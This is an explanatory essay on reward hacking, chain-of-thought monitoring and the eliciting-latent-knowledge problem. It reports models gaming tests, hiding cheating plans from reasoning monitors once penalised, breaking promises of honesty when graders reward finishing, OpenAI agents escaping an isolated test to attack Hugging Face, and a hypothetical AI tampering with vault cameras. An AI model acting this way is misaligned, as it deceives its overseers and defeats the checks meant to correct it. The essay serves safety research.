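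It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Of the studies Rogero reviews, one by the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, a set of impossible coding tasks, more capable models also generally cheated more, except for Claude models. On the SpecBench benchmark, more capable models cheated less. These studies used different tasks and definitions, and developers' training choices could easily matter more than capability.

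### What a proof checker measures

The score matches the intended property much better for mathematical proofs than for programs scored by tests. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. A proof can cover every input to a program, including those its tests leave out.

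Every proof the checker accepts is valid, unless the checker has a bug or the proof adds its own axioms. Searching harder for accepted proofs therefore just finds more valid ones. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors current models make. The checker would reject such a proof even if it might persuade a human reader.

A proof checker such as Lean does not verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose programmers want to prove that a sorting program works. They require each item in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmers also need to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

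Conventions can cause subtler mistakes. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Most software has no full formal specification, and nobody has a formal definition of code that is easy to maintain.

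### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can also detect cheating by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It often contains the plan to cheat. Rogero quotes one such passage, written by an OpenAI model during training, which ends with the words "Let's hack."

In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in coding tasks done by an advanced reasoning model that OpenAI was training. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs.

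METR wrote a classifier to look for reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring examples and 10 others chosen at random. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged examples contained reasoning about reward hacking, although the text was terse and often not in complete sentences.

Because this measurement works, developers might want to add it to the score by penalising any reasoning that mentions cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to Argon or any other released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report.

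During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them in its reasoning, down from 89, and left out about 46, up from 11. A developer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

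Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring process could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Why scoring a measurement can spoil it

To see why the penalty works badly, suppose an attempt scores 1 for passing the tests and loses λ if a monitor detects cheating in the reasoning.

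| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 |
| Fails honestly | 0 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning mentions it | 1 − λ |
| Cheats, and the reasoning does not mention it | 1 |

A large penalty makes open cheating earn less than honest failure, but it doesn't affect a cheat that the model doesn't mention and the monitor misses. Such a cheat earns as much as a real solution, so when the model cannot solve the task, it earns more than any other option, however large the penalty.

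The reasoning was informative at first because the model used it to work out what to do and the score didn't depend on whether it mentioned cheating. Once the score does depend on that, training selects for reasoning that looks innocent. This is another case of Goodhart's law, but here developers also lose the measurement they would have used to notice the problem.

Baker and colleagues had already found that direct training pressure on agents' reasoning could lead them to hide their intent while continuing to cheat. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called such training *The Most Forbidden Technique* and noted that very little pressure can cause the problem.

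Companies can apply this pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

Even when a model's reasoning is not scored, training may remove admissions of cheating from it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes toy experiments in which penalising a model's final output for admitting a certain kind of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. Google's comparison run did not show a similar decline in admissions in the reasoning, but its scoring may not have penalised them in the output. Developers would have to check for this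 effect in each new training setup.

### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

A model that often cheats on tests may have learned a few specific tricks, or it may have learned a more general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. On ordinary tasks, a model that tries to please its grader would act like one that tries to help its users, because a good grader rewards the behaviour that users want. Ordinary tasks are therefore poor evidence for distinguishing the two.

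Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of o3 for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., July 2026). The versions came from different stages of a single training run that had not included safety training. The researchers trained each version to believe that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and that its users or developers preferred another. If the model's behaviour moved towards what it believed the grader preferred, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

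According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model something more general than individual tricks. But the result comes from one training run, and companies normally add safety training before release. The experimenters also had to instil the beliefs artificially, and a model may respond differently to beliefs it forms by itself.

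A general tendency would be more worrying than a set of tricks because it could carry over to new tasks. Vaid found some evidence of this in a single experiment. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 32% of those that had not. Rogero also cites Anthropic research that found that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research.

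### Hidden tests and stricter graders

The usual remedy for a program like C in the leap-year example is to hide some of the tests, as designers do to detect overfitting. A program that memorises the answers to the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones. Hidden tests work less well against other kinds of cheating.

An agent might copy a correct solution. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, and Rogero reports that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A copied solution would pass hidden tests too, because it is correct. The user gets working code, but the score no longer measures whether the model can solve a problem nobody has solved before. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this cheating *solution contamination*. NIST had people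 confirm each case its detection tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

An agent might also find the hidden tests. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. OpenAI's newer models have very low scores on Gray Swan's tracker, but the tracker uses different tasks from METR's, so the two results do not show how much the company's models have improved.

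Developers can make the scorer harder to reach by running it on a separate machine. This would have stopped the three tricks that o3 used, since each one depended on access to the scorer's code or memory. The sources that Rogero reviews generally agree that such changes reduce cheating. But when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands for GitHub, a website that hosts code, agents tried other commands to get around the block.

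The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

A stricter grader might read the code and reject cheats. This could help in training, because a rejected attempt gets no reward. But it does not stop a cheat from spreading among agents that can see each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A team of agents would therefore need to remove rejected work from its shared record as well as label it.

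Graders that read code could also assess whether it is easy to maintain, which tests of its outputs cannot measure. But they would be judging quality by appearance, which can mislead them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programmers accepted more wrong programs after the model had trained to pass a few easy tests.

METR suggests using monitors to improve the scorer rather than to punish the model. When a monitor finds a cheat, the developers fix the loophole that allowed it. They don't base the reward on the model's reasoning, so the monitor remains useful for finding the next loophole. This takes more work than adding a penalty, and it can't fix a loophole that nobody has noticed.

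Another method, inoculation prompting, is intended to limit the damage from the cheating that remains. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so when it cheats it is still following instructions. This is intended to make it less likely to learn a general habit of disobeying or deceiving people. Rogero describes this as one of the more successful methods, but researchers have a poor understanding of why it works, and a 2026 study found that the bad behaviour could reappear in certain contexts.

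## Predicting the planets without learning why they move

A programmer who doubts a set of tests can run the program on another input and see whether the output is right, but some answers can't be checked this way. Flint's example is a world where people have machine learning but haven't discovered Newton's laws of motion and gravity. Astronomers there train a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead.

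The astronomers already have the predictions they need, but they would also like to know why the planets move as they do, and nobody can work that out from millions of weights. They therefore train a network to give a description in words along with each prediction. They score the predictions against observations. They don't know the true law, so they can't compare the description with it and instead score how short and plausible the description is.

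This could easily produce a network that is good at writing short descriptions that people believe. Newton's law might have scored badly, because many of his contemporaries could not accept that the sun pulls on planets across empty space, and preferred Descartes's theory that a whirling fluid carries them around.

Flint used the planets to explain an argument that Christiano had made in June 2020 in an essay called "Inaccessible Information".

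### What makes information accessible

Christiano describes two ways a fact can be accessible. People may be able to check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible facts. Or they may get it by transfer, when the simplest model that gives them accessible facts also gives them this one correctly. Information is accessible if people can reach it by using these two methods any number of times, and inaccessible otherwise.

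For example, an accurate physical simulation might be the simplest way to predict tomorrow. The same simulation could run for longer and predict next month, even if nobody had checked a monthly forecast during training. Christiano is unsure whether long-term predictions would transfer like this.

He gives ten pairs of questions to illustrate the distinction, including these three:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
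|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| Am I coughing? | What is happening with my immune system? |
| What is on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? |

The inaccessible fact in each pair helps cause the accessible one, so a model may represent the first in order to predict the second. A model that predicts Alice's words may represent her thoughts in detail. But it will not describe those thoughts unless it can also turn that representation into sentences, which it doesn't need to do to predict her words.

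### What networks learn from orbits

Flint assumed that the astronomers' network had in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because those laws are the most compact way to predict the planets' positions far ahead. Researchers have since run experiments similar to his example and found that the assumption does not always hold.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of orbits. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them left out distance. A simple method that was given the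 true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

The network may have learned something closer to Kepler's work. Before Newton, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses but could not explain why. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. They then tested whether a linear formula could calculate various quantities from the transformers' internal activity.

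| Past positions available | Fit for gravitational force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, while the network given two calculated something very close to the force. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because noise affected it less. Astronomers who kept the most accurate network would therefore have kept the one that did not rely on Newton's law. Even if it had output an accurate account of its method, that account would have described ellipses. Liu and colleagues could find the force in the other network because they knew to look for it, but Flint's astronomers would not have known to do so.

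The law is easier to extract if researchers build in part of the answer. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of data about the sun, the planets and their larger moons. They designed the network to obey Newton's second and third laws of motion, and it learned the force between each pair of bodies. A search through more than 100 million formulas then found Newton's law of gravity. The formula predicted the next three years of orbits better than the network it came from.

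This last result exposes a weakness in the planets example. Once someone has written down a law, astronomers can calculate orbits from it and compare them with observations, so a plausible but false law would usually fail. This comparison can't distinguish two laws that predict the same orbits, but it rules out most nonsense. Christiano worries about intuitions that nobody can write down as a formula and test, such as the programmer's hunch that some code will be hard to maintain. He is not worried about scientific hypotheses, because they are usually very simple.

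### M, M* and BAD

Christiano's main argument compares three models. M reports only facts that people can check. M*, an *honest reporter*, also answers other questions, giving its best estimate of the truth based on everything M has learned. BAD, an *evaluation simulator*, gives whatever answer its trainers will score highest. Christiano calls this strategy the instrumental policy.

The trainers want M*, which has to be more complex than M, because if the simplest model already explained what it had learned, that information would be accessible by transfer. They therefore need a score that ranks M* above M. This is easy because M does not produce coherent explanations, so the trainers can reward answers that are correct where they can check and plausible and consistent where they can't.

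However, BAD also does well on this score. The trainers calculate the score, so it is an accessible fact, and M is good at predicting accessible facts. BAD only has to replace each question with the question of which answer would score highest.

Let S(x, y) be the score for answering question x with y. If BAD predicts scores perfectly, it always picks the y with the highest score, so

S(x, BAD(x)) ≥ S(x, M*(x)) for every question x.

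This is true of any score the trainers could devise, including one with elaborate consistency checks, but it depends on how accurately M predicts scores. If M's estimate of a score is never wrong by more than ε, BAD's answer scores within 2ε of the best possible. A weak model could make large enough errors to do worse than M*, but this disadvantage shrinks as the model improves. Christiano expects it to disappear by the time models reach human level.

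An example adapted from *Introduction to inaccessible information* shows how BAD can do strictly better. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today, and the trainers give one point for a correct prediction and up to one more for a convincing explanation.

| Model | Explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| M | None | 1.0 |
| M* | Bob refuses ice cream every third day, and this is the third day | 1.3 |
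| BAD | Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold | 1.9 |

The true explanation sounds odd, so trainers score it lower. More careful trainers might never mark down a true answer, but M* and BAD would then get equal scores. The search method would determine which one training produces, as with the two fluent translators.

Christiano suspects that the search would favour BAD, which may be much simpler than M*. Suppose M* adds length t to the shortest program for M, and BAD adds length b. A search that prefers short programs will choose BAD whenever b is less than t. The length t has to cover translating everything M represents into words, including things people have no words for, while b covers one substitution that works for every question. That b is smaller is an intuition, since nobody knows how to measure either length for a large neural network.

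In a later post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano considers training a model on questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will answer harder ones honestly. He gives two more reasons to expect an evaluation simulator. People make predictable mistakes, and a model that reproduces them scores better than one that tells the truth. A model that already has to predict people in its work has most of the machinery it needs to predict their answers.

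He reports in the same post that many optimistic machine learning researchers expect the opposite. They think answering honestly is natural to learn, so capable enough models will also do it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Varied training may also make BAD more likely, as *Physics of RL* suggested with a toy model. Skill at working out what a grader rewards can improve with practice on any task and then help on all the others, while a skill specific to one task helps on few others. In the toy model, reasoning about the grader can start out very rare and still become dominant if there are enough different tasks. This result assumes that such reasoning gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

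Some evidence suggests that real models behave similarly. In one test that Højmark and colleagues ran on versions of o3, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The researchers had trained some copies on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and others on documents saying that it rewarded honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
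|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version would have looked honest to anyone who tested it only when it believed honesty would be rewarded. In another test, a model wrote that it should side with users over graders because graders would reward that. An evaluation simulator can therefore pass a test designed to detect evaluation simulators. These experiments tested how models act rather than whether they report hidden knowledge, so they support only part of Christiano's argument.

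### When inaccessible information becomes dangerous

A model that keeps useful knowledge to itself could be no worse than a missed opportunity. Christiano thinks it becomes a safety problem when three conditions hold:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge a plan only by results they can check.
2. Inaccessible information is a competitive advantage, and anyone who can't use it falls behind.
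3. Some AI systems can use it to gain influence in pursuit of goals of their own.

People clearly care about inaccessible facts. They want others to be happy, not just to smile on camera. Christiano doubts that anyone could find a checkable quantity that covers everything people care about.

To argue for the competitive advantage, he imagines a company that makes every decision by running A/B tests on numbers it can easily check. It would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators. It would make no progress in research and eventually be unable to hire anyone. A rival whose managers had good judgment about these things would overtake it.

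Much of this damage would eventually show up in the company's figures, so the example depends on the delay. Delays can be long, as Facebook's two-year test of its ranking showed, and some losses, such as the trust of an important ally, may be irreversible by the time anyone can measure them.

One commenter proposed scoring the company's resources by how well it could use them to pursue any of a wide range of goals. Christiano agreed that a way to measure this ability would be progress. But the commenter acknowledged that this ability is inaccessible too, because nobody can observe how well a company would have done at goals it never pursued.

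The third condition requires some long-term goal to be accessible. For instance, a model that has learned to maximise its reward over the next 50 minutes might go on to maximise its reward over the next 50 years. Christiano points out that people need one particular quantity to be accessible if they are to use AI for human flourishing, but an AI system could be dangerous if any goal that benefits from gaining influence is accessible.

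Suppose there are 100 such goals and each has an independent 2% chance of being accessible. The chance that the one goal people want is accessible is 2%, while the chance that at least one of the 100 is accessible is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real goals would not be independent, and this would narrow the gap, because a training method that made one accessible would probably do the same for others. Christiano also leaves open whether anyone would build a system that pursued such a goal, and how much harm it would do.

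### Replies to the argument

One commenter questioned the definition of accessible information. The simplest model that answers checkable questions might itself be an evaluation simulator, which would leave no reason to trust its answers to other questions. Christiano replied that transfer to those other questions counts only if the answers are correct, so the mass of Neptune isn't accessible just because a model outputs 100 kg.

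The commenter replied that correct transfer is then of little use, because nobody can tell it from incorrect transfer without some independent reason to trust the model. This seems right, and it makes the problem worse. The definition separates what a model will report truthfully from what it won't, but people can't safely act on an answer without knowing whether it is truthful. A reckless developer who acted on such answers anyway could still gain an advantage if they happened to be correct.

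Rohin Shah, summarising the essay in the Alignment Newsletter, raised a more hopeful possibility. He often thinks about alignment in terms of what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning still works far beyond the cases people can check. If it does, AI systems may well inherit this property and reason reliably about questions that nobody can check. The main risk would then be an AI system applying good reasoning to the wrong goal.

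Shah's reply is a reason to think that a model can work out the correct answers to questions we can't check. It is a weaker reason to think that the model will output those answers, because BAD can reason as well as M* and still output something else.

Another reader doubted that gaining access to the information would be enough. A system with a simple goal of its own can plan directly using everything it knows. An overseen system has to work through something people can evaluate, such as an argument that convinces a judge, and this extra step makes it perform worse. The reader expected any method for removing the step to introduce either a new drawback or a new weakness that a hostile system could exploit. "Introduction to inaccessible information" similarly predicts that training models to explain themselves truthfully would take longer than training them only to be capable.

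The network that Liu and colleagues restricted to two positions represented the force more precisely but predicted less well. However, the formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted predicted better than the original network. A simple law may improve predictions because it leaves out the network's accidental errors, but translating a complex body of intuition into a simple law might lose much of it.

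Some knowledge may not translate into human concepts at all. "Introduction to inaccessible information" gives the example of Alice, who is coughing because of exotic nanobots that a model can represent but people have never thought of. The model might output only that she is ill, which is what a person would say from seeing her cough. Christiano has argued that such gaps may not matter much if people can still understand the consequences, in this case what the nanobots will do to Alice.

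### Possible lines of attack

Christiano offered several ideas for getting an honest reporter instead of an evaluation simulator:

- Weak models may start out honest. Trainers could use each version of a model to check the next, so that a sudden switch to strategic answers would stand out.
- Even a crude understanding of a model's internal workings might show whether it is reporting its beliefs or predicting its score.
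- BAD has to work out what is true and then decide what to say, so honesty may take less computation. But a general preference for cheap models over simple ones could make them less capable.
- Two models that can't communicate but have to give matching answers might find the truth easiest to agree on. Christiano thought this particular scheme unlikely to work.
- Trainers could keep a model from learning enough about its training to predict its score. He distrusted this because it would probably fail as models became more capable.

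He also noted that his argument was informal and might contain a gap. He suggested writing it as a proof that the problem has no solution, then looking for the step that fails. Flint concluded instead that developers should rely more on design and less on search. Christiano kept looking for a way to make search safe, and he and his colleagues later tried out training strategies on an imaginary diamond vault watched by cameras.

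## A diamond vault watched by cameras

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates the building's many sensors and motorised devices because the owner doesn't know how. The owner can see the diamond only through a camera.

The intended property is that the diamond stays in the vault, and the proxy is what the cameras show. Anyone can understand what it means for the diamond to be in the vault, so this example avoids the vagueness of questions about what Alice is thinking or whether some code will be hard to maintain.

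### How the vault chooses its actions

The main part of the system is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether sample predictions look good, and the developers train another model to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for the action sequence a with the highest value of

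J(P(v, a)),

where v is the video so far, P is the predictor and J is the model of people's judgments.

A person can follow some of these sequences, such as shutting a door in front of a robber. Others are far too complicated to follow, and one of these might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief steals the real one. Its predicted video would look just like that of a successful defence, so it would get the same score.

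The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and his co-authors think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. It might fail against a system that plans well enough to fool every camera, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

To predict the video correctly after someone tampers with the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore proposes adding a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answers are true, the owner can reject a bad plan without understanding how it works.

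The diamond's location is a latent variable for the owner, so the problem of training such a reporter is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

### Training on easy questions

The baseline strategy is to train the reporter on situations that people fully understand. A weak AI operates the vault, and when it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough for anyone to notice. People answer questions about what happened, and the developers train the reporter to match those answers. The developers hope the reporter will then answer truthfully about plans that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible because the predictor already represents what is going on, and the reporter might simply put that into words.

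To see how it could fail, they suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Given observations of some variables, one can calculate the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose a person thinks that a plan has a 10% chance of letting a thief take the diamond, and that a thief would manage to fake the video 1% of the time. Without a fake, the video shows the truth. If the video shows the diamond, the person's probability that it has gone is

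(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%.

The predictor's net includes the camera's wiring. If a plan reroutes the video feed and lets a thief in, the predictor may assign theft a probability near 100%.

An honest reporter, which Christiano and his co-authors call the direct translator, translates from the predictor's variables to the person's. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The reporter finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching value.

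An evaluation simulator takes only the video so far, the actions and the predicted video, and calculates what a person would conclude from them. This is the policy that Christiano had earlier called BAD. The two reporters would answer as follows when asked whether the diamond is safe:

| What happens | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A door stops the robber | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
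| Someone covers the camera with an obviously fake photograph | No | No |
| The plan reroutes the video feed in a way nobody can follow | No | Yes |

The first three cases can appear in training, and both reporters get full marks on them. The fourth would distinguish the reporters, but people would label it wrongly. Any such mistakes in the training data would favour the simulator.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" models the predictor as a Bayes net. Real neural networks are much messier, but the paper argues that a strategy meant to work for any predictor should also work for a simple one. It treats the research as a game in which a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker looks for a situation where it fails. The breaker wins only if the reporter gives a clearly false answer to a plain question, even though the reporter can understand the question and the predictor represents the right answer.

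A counterexample of this kind shows that a strategy can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses on the worst case out of concern that methods that work on human-level systems could break down soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop new ones.

### Labellers who know more

One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what their plan is meant to do, so they can label it correctly even when the observers can't.

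Suppose a person could find 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and decides that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training and is penalized.

But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws, and lose no marks. It would still fail when the vault's AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

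The next strategy is to teach people such facts, using AI assistants to speed up science. Debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling might produce these assistants, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods do so safely. They object that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge using much less computing power than any process that people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computing power to train than one that can also explain why. They want a method that needs only a little more computing power than an unsafe system, since otherwise someone may choose the unsafe one.

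*Imitative generalization* is meant to avoid this drawback. A computer searches for the change to people's Bayes net that would best help them predict the videos, and people then use the improved net to operate the vault and answer questions. This helps if the search adds facts about transistors without changing people's idea of a diamond. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds, in which case people can't use it to say where the diamond is.

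*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also uses evaluators of different quality. It trains a language model on a range of levels of oversight so that, when deployed, the model can answer as if to an ideal evaluator. The 2021 counterexample could apply here too, because the model might learn to simulate increasingly careful people and treat the ideal evaluator as a very careful person who still knows nothing about the transistors.

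### Translating between two models of the world

Christiano and his co-authors call the difference between the machine's concepts and ours an *ontology mismatch*. The standard example is an AI that represents only atoms, while people think about solid objects. They think such a clean-cut mismatch is unlikely, and probably easier to handle than most.

Conversely, an AI might make long-range predictions about society from principles that don't refer to what individuals want or believe. It could probably still predict what individuals would say, which is all an evaluation simulator needs.

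The main worry is about concepts that people have no words for. Researchers who look inside language models recognise only some of the calculations they find. The others may be ordinary concepts that the researchers haven't yet identified, or they may have no short explanation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares the task to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the universe's rules by experiment, but with the code they might find the part that represents a diamond within a few years. The right match could be obvious once somebody found it, but training a reporter would require a procedure for recognising the right match in any given model, which nobody has.

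### Penalties on how the reporter works

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers can penalise some feature of how a reporter reaches its answers. Training then looks for the reporter r with the lowest value of

L(r) + λR(r),

where L is its error on the training questions, R is the penalty and λ sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters have the same error, the one with the lower penalty wins. The developers need a penalty that is always lower for the honest reporter.

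Developers might penalise the reporter for using more computation. An evaluation simulator must work out what a person would conclude, while an honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already calculated. But as the predictor grows, simulating a person may take the same amount of computation, while translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms may take more.

Suppose simulation takes 10 billion steps, and translation takes one step for every 100 variables in the predictor. With 100 billion variables, translation takes one billion steps, so penalising computation favours the honest reporter. With 10 trillion variables, translation takes 100 billion steps, so the penalty favours the simulator. Penalising the length of the reporter's program can fail in the same way.

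This counterexample is less decisive than the earlier ones. Some questions might be so hard to answer by simulating a person that reusing the predictor's work would always take less computation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set made of such questions.

Another penalty would discourage reporters from depending on the visible outcome. The simulator needs the final video, which the predictor calculates last. Developers could therefore penalize each reporter for its own computation plus all the computation that produced whatever it reads. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has calculated whether the owner will see the rip.

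A more careful robber defeats this penalty. He first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has rigged the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft hasn't happened yet. The simulator can answer "safe" immediately, but the honest reporter has to wait to see what the robber does.

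Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Tampering might be visible in one of two almost identical break-ins and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions it only when it is visible looks suspicious. Complexity theory offers some encouragement, because a weak judge can settle many more questions by interrogating two provers separately than by interrogating one. The provers have trouble keeping a false story consistent because neither knows what the judge has asked the other.

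But a dishonest reporter could work out which answers would look consistent to a person. The computation this takes depends mostly on the checks people can apply, so with a large enough predictor it might again take less computation than translation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this argument far from conclusive and says that some consistency check may well favour honesty.

None of their strategies survived, but they thought several had exposed weaknesses in the counterexamples. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

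### A weather reporter

The SmartVault arguments are informal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and the reward it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding.

Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather:

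| Variable | Type | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Y: whether the sun shone | Chance | Affects the measurements, but nobody observes it |
| M₁, M₂, M₃: temperature, rainfall, wind speed | Chance | The agent and the developers both see them |
| Q: the question | Chance | The agent sees it |
| D: the agent's answer | Decision | Depends on Q and the measurements |
| U: the reward | Utility | Depends on D and on what the developers can see |

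If the question is about temperature, the developers can set U to 1 when D = M₁ and to 0 otherwise. They can't do the same for sunshine because they have no record of Y, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

A latent variable can sometimes become observable. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. Developers can likewise buy better instruments, but they are unlikely ever to observe everything they want to ask about.

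The diagram can also represent changes in conditions. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, an agent that learns of this should stop relying on the gauge. Friedl and his co-authors call an agent *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under every such change.

### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, so that D = Y. It is *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most likely, which means that no other value of Y has a higher probability

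P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes),

where P_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. An honest agent gives only honest answers.

Honesty and truthfulness can differ. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat a wrong call because he lacks information, and is then honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes and overrules their correct calls. He is also honest, but his mistakes come from a bad model of the world.

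Friedl and colleagues prove that if agents are sufficiently capable and their observations settle the answer, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honesty. In practice, developers can reward only answers that an evaluator believes are true.

### Two theorems about evaluators

According to Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and behaves as an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth.

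Suppose the sun shines on 40% of warm, windy days, but the evaluator judges by temperature and marks all of them as sunny. The honest answer, "no sun", never earns the reward on those days, and "sun" always does. Random errors have a different effect. If the evaluator knew the truth but pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, "no sun" would match the evaluator's verdict with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%,

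so the honest answer would still pay best.

The theorem covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided that the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects only the reward. It also applies only to perfect reward-seekers. A real model with limited capability might never learn a rare mistake, and would lose little reward by answering honestly.

Theorem 5.2 deals with perfect feedback. It has four conditions:

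1. The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is never wrong in the training conditions.
3. The evaluator is wrong in at least one condition outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training conditions.

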